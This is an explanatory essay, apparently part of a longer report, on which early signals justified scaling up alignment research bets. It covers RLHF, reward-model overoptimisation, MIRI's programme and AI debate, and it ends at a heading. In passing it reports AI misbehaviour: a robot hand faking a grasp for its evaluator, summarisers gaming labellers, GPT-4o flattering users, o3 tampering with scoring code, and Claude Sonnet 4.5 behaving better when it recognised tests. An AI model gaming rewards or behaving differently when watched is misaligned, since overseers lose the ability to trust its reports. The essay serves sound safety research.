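# Evidence used to justify scaling up an alignment research bet

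## What it means to scale up an alignment research bet

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be certain a machine's purpose is one they actually want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

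Most of this work now concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and act on a user's behalf. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so researchers can't check it by reading the code. They can instead change the training, test the finished model from outside, or examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text.

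There are many ideas for making AI systems safe and little certainty about which will work. An alignment research bet is a line of research that someone funds before anyone knows whether it will work. It usually begins as a prototype, with a few people, a small model and some early result. Scaling up means moving to a full team, large models or a funded programme.

### What scaling up costs

A prototype can take very little compute and staff time. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training and evaluating a toy model took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and training one sparse autoencoder on a language model took about 24 hours on one data-centre chip. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned features, are the most contested recent case of a scaled-up bet. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,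 a team that studies the inner workings of models says it aims to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and to drop the direction if there is no such signal.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of these networks for the company's Gemma 2 models, was a much larger project of the same kind. Researchers trained more than 400 networks, used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 (OpenAI's large language model of 2020) and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Its larger successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. By the time of that release, the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

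People are probably the scarcer resource. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field of technical AI safety at about 600 full-time workers, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 10 at the nonprofit Redwood Research. A new team of twenty would take about 3% of the field. The analysis fits a growth rate of 21% a year, which implies roughly 100 additional people in the most recent year, so the team would equal about a fifth of that year's growth. These figures are one author's guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and several commenters thought them too low, one of them by 50 to 100%, though doubling the total would only halve the team's shares.

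Assigning twenty people to one bet keeps them from working on others, and there are many. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes about 800 links for a single year. Time also matters because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. A team that spends two years on an approach that fails will face more capable models without a new method for aligning them.

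*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, leaving the choice of direction as the main bottleneck. If that is right, prototypes will take less work to build and become far more numerous, and many will show encouraging early results.

### Six signals

A signal is an early result or argument that people offer as a reason to scale up. Most signals fall into six kinds.

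- A toy model is a very small system that researchers build to exhibit a mechanism they presume to exist in large models. It can show that the mechanism is possible, but not that a large model works that way.
- A qualitative demonstration is a vivid example of a method working, without a measured comparison. It establishes that the method worked at least once and leaves open how often it fails.
- A scaling curve is a plot of how some measure changes as model size, data or compute grows. It can show that a trend holds over the measured range, though not that it continues past the last point or that the measure matters.
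- A proxy metric is a quantity that is easy to measure and that stands in for the usefulness people care about. It can rank two versions of a method on that quantity without telling anyone how much usefulness a better score buys.
- A downstream win is a victory over simpler methods on a practical task. It is evidence that the method does something real, but only on that task and only against the rivals that somebody thought to try.
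- A theoretical argument is a chain of reasoning from assumptions to the conclusion that an approach will work, or that nothing else will. It can reach systems that do not exist yet, and it cannot establish that those systems will satisfy the assumptions.

The term "downstream win" needs a more exact definition, because a careless comparison can make almost any method look like it has achieved one. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* counts a task as downstream only if its goal makes no reference to interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Making a model more honest qualifies, but explaining how it implements a behaviour does not, since only interpretability could accomplish that. The method must also beat the baselines, the simplest rival methods, under the same conditions. For honesty, the baselines would include telling the model to be honest, showing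 it a few honest answers, and training it further on the same data.

Finding the right baseline is hard even for people who are trying. The same essay describes SHIFT, a technique for building a classifier that infers people's professions from biographies without relying on their gender. Its developers compared SHIFT with the only reasonable baseline they could think of. The essay's author later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training an ordinary classifier worked about as well as SHIFT. Word deletion would fail on many similar tasks, but SHIFT might fail on them too. Until someone finds a task where one method does better than the other, SHIFT's win over the first baseline is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

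Barez, Haklay and colleagues want practical results to carry even more weight. Their position paper argues that interpretability is missing a standard of evaluation, and that the standard should be whether an insight enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research. One commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected to this approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance. In the commenter's view, demanding a theory of impact (a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to safer AI systems) steers people away from such discoveries. The essay concedes that part of the field should follow curiosity. The objection seems strongest for prototypes. It has less force once a bet needs twenty people and a large share of the available compute, because a bet of that size leaves less room for other researchers to follow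 their own curiosity.

### Three meanings of "useful"

People who disagree about whether a bet succeeded often disagree about what it was meant to achieve. A method can help companies build products their customers prefer. It can help with safety work on present models, for instance by making it easier to find or fix a dangerous tendency before release. Or it can be likely to help with much more capable models, whose work people may not be able to check.

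The goals of alignment research can differ and even conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals that share the name alignment: systems that reliably do their tasks, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not pursue undesirable aims of their own to the point of taking over. Work that stops a model from making up facts clearly serves the first. Someone worried about takeover may object to that work because it also makes the system more competent, and they fear a competent system with bad aims.

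Google DeepMind recounts how a technique proved useful on a present model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they associated with awareness of being in a test, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The technique helped with a real audit, but nobody can test today whether it would work on a far more capable model.

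Claims about much more capable models therefore rest on stand-ins. The difficulty, according to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, is that this research matters most in worlds that AI development will already have radically transformed. Stand-ins can also differ from what they represent. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Models that researchers could only imagine in 2017 now exist, so the older bets have been partly tested on the kind of models they were meant for.

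Each signal behind each case receives one of three verdicts. The signal predicted usefulness if later tests found the benefit that people had inferred from it. It misled if later tests for that benefit did not find it, or found that a simple baseline provided just as much. The verdict is undetermined if nobody ran a fair test, if the tests conflict, or if the relevant models do not exist yet. The verdict on a signal can also depend on what "useful" means. For example, a result may correctly predict success in products but mislead people about far more capable systems.

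### How much a signal is worth

The natural question to ask about a signal is how often good bets produce it. It is only half of the right question, since useless bets may produce it nearly as often. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two rates:

$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{useful})\,P(\text{useful})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{useful})\,P(\text{useful}) + P(\text{signal} \mid \text{useless})\,P(\text{useless})}$$

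Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 out of every 1,000 research bets are useful, so the prior (the probability before any evidence) is 10%. Suppose also that 80% of useful bets and 60% of useless ones can produce a striking demonstration. That makes 80 useful bets and 540 useless ones. A funder who sees such a demonstration should put the chance that the bet is useful at 80 out of 620, or about 13%, which is only slightly above the prior.

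A second signal might appear in 50% of useful bets but only 5% of useless ones. Among the bets that show it, 50 are useful and 45 are useless, so seeing it raises the chance that a bet is useful from 10% to about 53%. Although half of the useful bets lack this signal, it gives the funder much stronger evidence than the demonstration does, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 10 for this signal and 1.3 for the demonstration. The signal's absence is much weaker evidence. With these numbers, it lowers the chance from 10% to between 5% and 6%, which is a reason for caution but hardly proof of failure.

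Saliency maps are a real example. These pictures are meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to a network's classification, and they often looked compelling, with a bird's eye and beak picked out. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* recounts that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the pictures looked just as convincing. A convincing picture was therefore almost no evidence that the technique revealed what a network had learned. The technique may still have uses. The same essay relays a report from a colleague, Martin Wattenberg, that some researchers had used saliency maps to notice labels written inside their images.

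Searching for good examples makes this worse. If a useless method yields an impressive example in 5% of attempts (another invented number), a team that tries twenty prompts has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Readers who see only the best example can't tell how many attempts came before it. Signals from a single team also tend to share flaws. If a toy model and a demonstration rest on the same mistaken assumption, they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

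### How the cases were chosen

Nobody knows these rates for alignment research, and eight cases are far too few to estimate them. The cases can show how a particular signal held up or went wrong, and which later test settled whether it was right.

All eight cases left a good public record, grew well beyond a prototype or drew sustained funding, and later faced some kind of test. Each of these conditions biases the sample. Bets that never grew are missing, so we cannot use these cases to find good ideas that were dropped because they lacked an impressive early result. Requiring a good public record favours the few companies and nonprofits that publish a lot, and excludes most projects that companies quietly abandoned. Later tests exist mostly for methods that are easy to test, which probably favours methods that are useful on present models over those that would be useful on future ones.

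The first of these biases distorts the Bayesian calculation the most. Nearly every bet that attracted substantial funding had some persuasive signal behind it, whether or not the bet was any good. A case in which a signal misled people proves that bets without the expected benefit can produce that signal. But a sample of funded bets can't be used to count the other bets that produced it and never found a funder.

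## Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. For most of what people want from a machine, nobody knows how to write a formula for that number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. In 2017 researchers were trying it on simulated robots and old video games. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to train language models on requests from its own customers. It has since become standard practice for chatbots, a scale few alignment prototypes have reached.

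### How the method works

The process has three steps. First, a person sees two attempts at the same task, such as two short video clips or two summaries of an article, and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

Second, researchers train a reward model, a network that gives each attempt a score $r$ and uses the scores to predict which attempt a person will choose:

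$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The reward model uses the gap between two scores to calculate the chance that a person picks one option over the other, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If A scores two points higher than B, the reward model gives an 88% chance that the person picks A. If the person does pick A, the loss is 0.13. If they pick B, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the two scores much more strongly to correct the mistake.

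Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its attempts earn higher scores. For language models, researchers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to that answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is $2.3\beta$ for an answer that has become ten times as probable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a model for positive-sounding text without this penalty, and it produced strings of disconnected words that scored well. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, so a model that drifts far enough from that text can get meaningless high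 scores.

### The backflip and the hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced the method with a video of a simulated robot doing backflips. A person had supplied about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and by their account the result was a lot less elegant. This gave the demonstration a baseline, but the researchers had supplied the feedback themselves and did not measure elegance.

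Christiano and colleagues had better evidence from less memorable experiments. They took tasks that already had a reward formula, hid the formula from the program, and checked how much of the true reward it earned after learning from comparisons alone. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward.

Training with human feedback gave mixed results on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human comparisons for each. In the driving game Enduro, the program trained this way did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert it never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human feedback on these benchmark tasks came from a single run, so small differences mean little.

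The researchers estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

The same work also contained two warnings. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score, and the volleys went on indefinitely. In another task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to the person watching to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could fix it because they knew what a real grasp was and could check for one.

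Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, cautioned in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results covered only very simple environments.

### Summarisers that learned to copy

OpenAI next applied the method to language. The papers don't record how the company decided to invest, but they show who did the work and on what scale. Christiano and Amodei both joined the next study, in which Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 using labellers supplied by a contractor, Scale AI. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the introduction to Filan's (2021) interview with him.

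In the easier half of the study, people chose the best of four continuations of a story. After 5,000 of these comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

The harder tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human judgements. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. These results worried the researchers, who looked more closely and found that the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A baseline that simply copied the first three sentences beat the model 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

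The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some labellers may also have checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. As with the hand, the model learned what the labellers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted.

A programming error showed that the optimisation was effective even when it had the wrong target. While restructuring the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The error also reversed the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished.

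A funder who required the summarisation work to beat the simplest baseline would have stopped it here. OpenAI continued, and I think that decision was defensible even without hindsight, because the researchers had a specific diagnosis of why it had fallen short.

The researchers blamed the quality of the labels, which was hard to control because they collected labels continuously while the model trained. They proposed collecting labels in batches instead, and a follow-up study could test whether that helped.

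### From summaries to a product

In a follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

This time the method beat strong baselines. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but after a correction for length people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news well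 after training only on Reddit posts.

Costs had grown too. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one GPU, and labelling took thousands of hours. Because of the expense, the team skipped an important baseline, which was to train a model to imitate high-quality human-written summaries that took the same effort to collect.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to almost anything a customer might type. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked model outputs to train a reward model. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the system, called InstructGPT, so the research was already using data from deployment.

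Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source, InstructGPT included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias. It still accepted false premises and sometimes ignored instructions.

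| Study | Year | Authors | Largest language model trained with feedback | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 6 | none (robots and games) | up to 5,500 comparisons per task |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 8 | 774 million parameters | up to 60,000 judgements per task |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 9 | 6.7 billion | about 65,000 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | 20 | 175 billion | rankings for 33,000 prompts, plus 13,000 prompts with example answers |

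Judging by author counts, a crude measure of staffing, the team grew gradually. The amount of human data also grew gradually, while the models grew more than 200-fold in three years. The largest jump in model size came after the 2020 study had beaten strong baselines.

### How far can one push a reward model?

A reward model is a proxy metric, and the 2020 study had already shown that it fails under heavy optimisation. As Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder against an early reward model, people's ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Measuring this effect carefully with real people would be expensive.

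In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a cheaper substitute for human labellers, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. This let them optimise a language model against a small reward model as hard as they liked and measure the gold reward at every stage.

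They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from the original's. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. For this method the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

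The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ (not the penalty strength above) describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, choosing the best of 10 answers gives $d = 1.18$ and a gold reward of 0.90. The best of 1,400 gives $d = 2.5$ and the peak gold reward, 1.25. With 60,000 answers, $d$ rises to 3.16 and the gold reward falls to 1.16, even though the reward model's score for the chosen answer is higher than before. A team that saw only that score would generate over 40 times as many samples as at the peak and get a slightly worse answer. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would double both the distance to the peak and the gold reward there.

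This scaling curve was better evidence than most because the researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. $\beta$ also fell smoothly as reward models got larger, which gave developers a reason to pay for larger ones. In this setup, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

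*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that skip the separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research often took the reward model as given, without asking how much drift its preference data could support. Accurate scaling laws that answer this question are still a goal of that research.

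The gold reward model was correct by definition, so the experiments also left out the problem with the hand, which is that real labellers can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this as their main limitation. They also said that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What the backflip predicted

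The method demonstrated in 2017 did prove useful in products, but the demonstration was weak evidence at the time because a method that worked only in simulators would have produced the same backflip. The robotics results were more informative because they supported a specific claim, that a reward model reduces the need for human feedback enough to make training with it practical, and this claim later held for language models. The comparisons with baselines in 2020 and 2022 were a far stronger justification for spending on large models.

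Some people in AI safety count RLHF's commercial success against the bet. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guesses that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. If more capable AI is dangerous and safety research needs time, a method that speeds up product development could do more harm than good.

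In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still stands behind his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. He starts from the view that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve humans. He argues that much of the older alignment work addresses problems RLHF already solves and misses the important ways in which RLHF fails. He also argues that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have adopted it anyway. But he denies that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

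The two sides disagree mostly about how well ChatGPT would have done without learning from human feedback. One reply in the thread holds that it would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. The critic answers that such data would have been much harder to produce and control. InstructGPT offers some evidence, since labellers preferred it 73% of the time to a version trained only to imitate example answers. That gap seems too large to say that imitation works "nearly as well", but the imitation model had just 13,000 prompts to learn from, and labellers' preferences don't measure commercial success.

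The harm is also smaller than the $10 billion suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes the $10 billion 2 to 5% of it, but thought this money would speed up dangerous AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment. By the reply's estimate, withholding ChatGPT altogether would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. These are all guesses, and the thread doesn't settle them.

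Learning from human feedback has a mixed record as safety work on present models. InstructGPT made up facts less often, as people had hoped. But a model that learns from approval can also learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it praised users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said this was partly because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. The tendency is familiar enough that Anthropic researchers have deliberately trained a model to flatter reward models, as an exercise for auditors.

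Reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job, has also appeared outside toy experiments. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, had cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed or scored their work. Computers usually score such tasks, so this is stronger evidence about optimising imperfect rewards in general than about human feedback.

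It is still unknown whether the backflip result carries over to much more capable models. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, so the demonstration could not test what happens when people can't judge the work. The hand example did test that on a small scale, and the method failed until the researchers gave the evaluators a better view. Stiennon and colleagues left tasks that people can't easily evaluate as a problem for future research and suggested training AI systems to help with the judging. OpenAI later studied a related question by having weak models supervise stronger ones.

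## Bets made on theory: MIRI and AI debate

Research on human feedback had working experiments from its first paper, but two other bets of the same period started from arguments about systems that did not exist yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, argued that nobody understood intelligence well enough to align a very capable AI, and it built up a team to work on that problem. At OpenAI, three researchers argued that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems debate each other. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their programme within about three years. Debate is still an active line of research, although its early tests with people mostly went badly.

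### The case for becoming less confused

MIRI has changed its mind about large questions before. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, a mathematical study of how an agent that is itself part of the world could reason and make decisions.

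In 2017 MIRI added a second programme, which needed more engineers. It attributed the expansion to recent changes in its overall view of the strategic landscape (MIRI, 2017). MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gave the full case, mostly in the voice of Nate Soares, the executive director.

Soares began with gradient descent, the procedure behind modern AI, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to improve its output. He argued that developers could reach very capable AI this way without understanding what they had made, much as evolution produced human brains with no understanding to guide it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet humans went on to invent birth control. A system trained towards one target could likewise pursue another, and Soares thought existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were too muddled to prevent this.

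He called the remedy deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which neither he at ten nor the best mathematicians of 1700 could think about coherently. He could by twenty, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and passed them on. MIRI hoped to do the same for alignment before anyone built a dangerous system.

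In its new research, MIRI looked for different foundations for optimization, an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. The team wrote software to test its intuitions, much of it in Haskell. The software work was also MIRI's argument for growth, because MIRI believed good engineers from many backgrounds could make progress on the new programme, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

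Soares offered the researchers' own experience as evidence of progress. He said that strands of work that had seemed unrelated were connecting, and that he had stumbled on a solution to an older problem from the agent foundations agenda while working on the new ideas. He conceded that anyone looking for deconfusion would have to recognize it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

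Outsiders could not check even that much, because MIRI had also decided to keep most of its results private by default. It feared that a good theory of optimization might speed up AI capabilities, and its researchers reported thinking more freely in private. MIRI acknowledged in the update that it would get less scientific feedback from elsewhere and that donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting.

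### What the funders had to go on

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to one very positive review by a machine learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

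The review was about logical induction, an earlier MIRI result on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The review was decent evidence that MIRI could do good mathematics, but much weaker evidence for a software-heavy programme that had only just begun. Open Philanthropy didn't claim otherwise. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, and it justified the grant by citing a nontrivial chance that research so different from everyone else's would prove extremely valuable.

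Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI grew more than its stated case for them did. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a further $2.65 million over two years. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant of $7.7 million over two years, about three times as much per year as the 2017 grant. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant the largest it had ever received and expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021.

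| Year | MIRI's spending, all programmes | New general grant from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million (budget) | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018 | just over $3.75 million | none |
| 2019 | about $6 million | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2020 | slightly above $7.4 million | $7.7 million over two years |

MIRI meant to "grow big and grow fast" (*2018 in Review*, 2019) and aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. It came close, reporting eight new researchers and a ninth due in February, who would bring the team to 20 (MIRI, 2019). It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

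The one public attempt to measure progress covered the older agenda. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had predicted how far MIRI's published research would get in 2018 in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. When he graded the results, two areas matched his prediction and three fell short. He gave a 1 to work on how an agent can model a world that contains it, where he had predicted a 3. MIRI cautioned that the grades were a poor guide to overall progress because more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. For the same reason, it registered no predictions for 2019. The privacy policy therefore also removed one of the few checks outsiders could follow.

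Soares's report for 2019 again described how the work felt. He said he was becoming steadily less confused each week, for instance when he realised that order theory (the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies) was the right tool for three problems that had looked dissimilar. He was disappointed by how long the work was taking, but he expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

### "Largely failed"

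A year later, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had received the largest grant in its history eight months earlier.

Soares was unsure whether the research had failed because of poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI stopped partly because the work was slow. Soares thought alignment research had a deadline, so a project that was too slow should give way to one with a real chance of finishing in time. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. Several people at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory.

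After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI changed course again in 2023. It put policy and public communication above research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for agreements between governments. The agent foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to yield significant results soon enough.

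MIRI (2025) described governance work on how to halt the development of superintelligence, and a fundraiser that winter brought in $3.4 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports a further $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. This money supports a different strategy, so it isn't evidence about whether the 2017 research was sound.

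The theoretical argument of 2018 made two claims. The first, that more engineers would bring results in time, misled people, in the judgement of those who had made it and who knew the unpublished work best. The second, that alignment needs new foundations, is undetermined, because no one can infer whether those foundations exist from a project that failed for unknown reasons. Open Philanthropy's bet is harder to fault than MIRI's forecast, since a funder who pays for a small chance of a very large benefit should expect to lose most of the time. But other researchers learned very little from the failure, because hardly anyone could examine it.

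### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addressed the problem with the robot hand, where the person watching could not tell a real grasp from a fake one. It proposed giving that person a second expert whose job is to expose the first. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had both worked on the robot hand experiment.

Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Bali, and the other objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The first can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of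 the passport problem independently, and only has to settle the last small point in dispute.

This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. "AI safety via debate" supports that claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the work it takes to solve or check them. A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. With one helper, the judge can also solve problems in the class NP, where the helper can supply a proof that is quick to check. To show that a large number is not prime, for example, the helper names two factors and the judge multiplies them.

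Two opposing helpers can take the judge further still. Imagine a board game with 10 legal moves at each turn that always ends after 20 turns. It has $10^{20}$ possible games, far too many to examine. One debater claims that a certain first move guarantees a win, and the other denies it. They settle the matter by playing. The sceptic picks the reply most likely to break the claim, the first debater answers, and after 20 moves the judge looks at one finished game and sees who won. If both played perfectly, the claim was true exactly when the first debater won. In symbols, the judge has learned the truth of

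$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots \; J(q, x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = 1$$

which means that there is a move $x_1$ such that, for every reply $x_2$, there is a move $x_3$, and so on, after which the judge $J$ rules for the first debater on question $q$. A judge who can check only the final position can in this way settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger than NP.

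The result holds only for optimal play, which requires each debater to find the best move at every turn. In the worst case, that means searching the whole debate tree, which is the work debate was meant to spare the judge. If the honest debater can't find the refutation, the liar wins. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs on the last step, but a real judge may be biased, tired, or swayed by one debater's manner.

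### Six pixels

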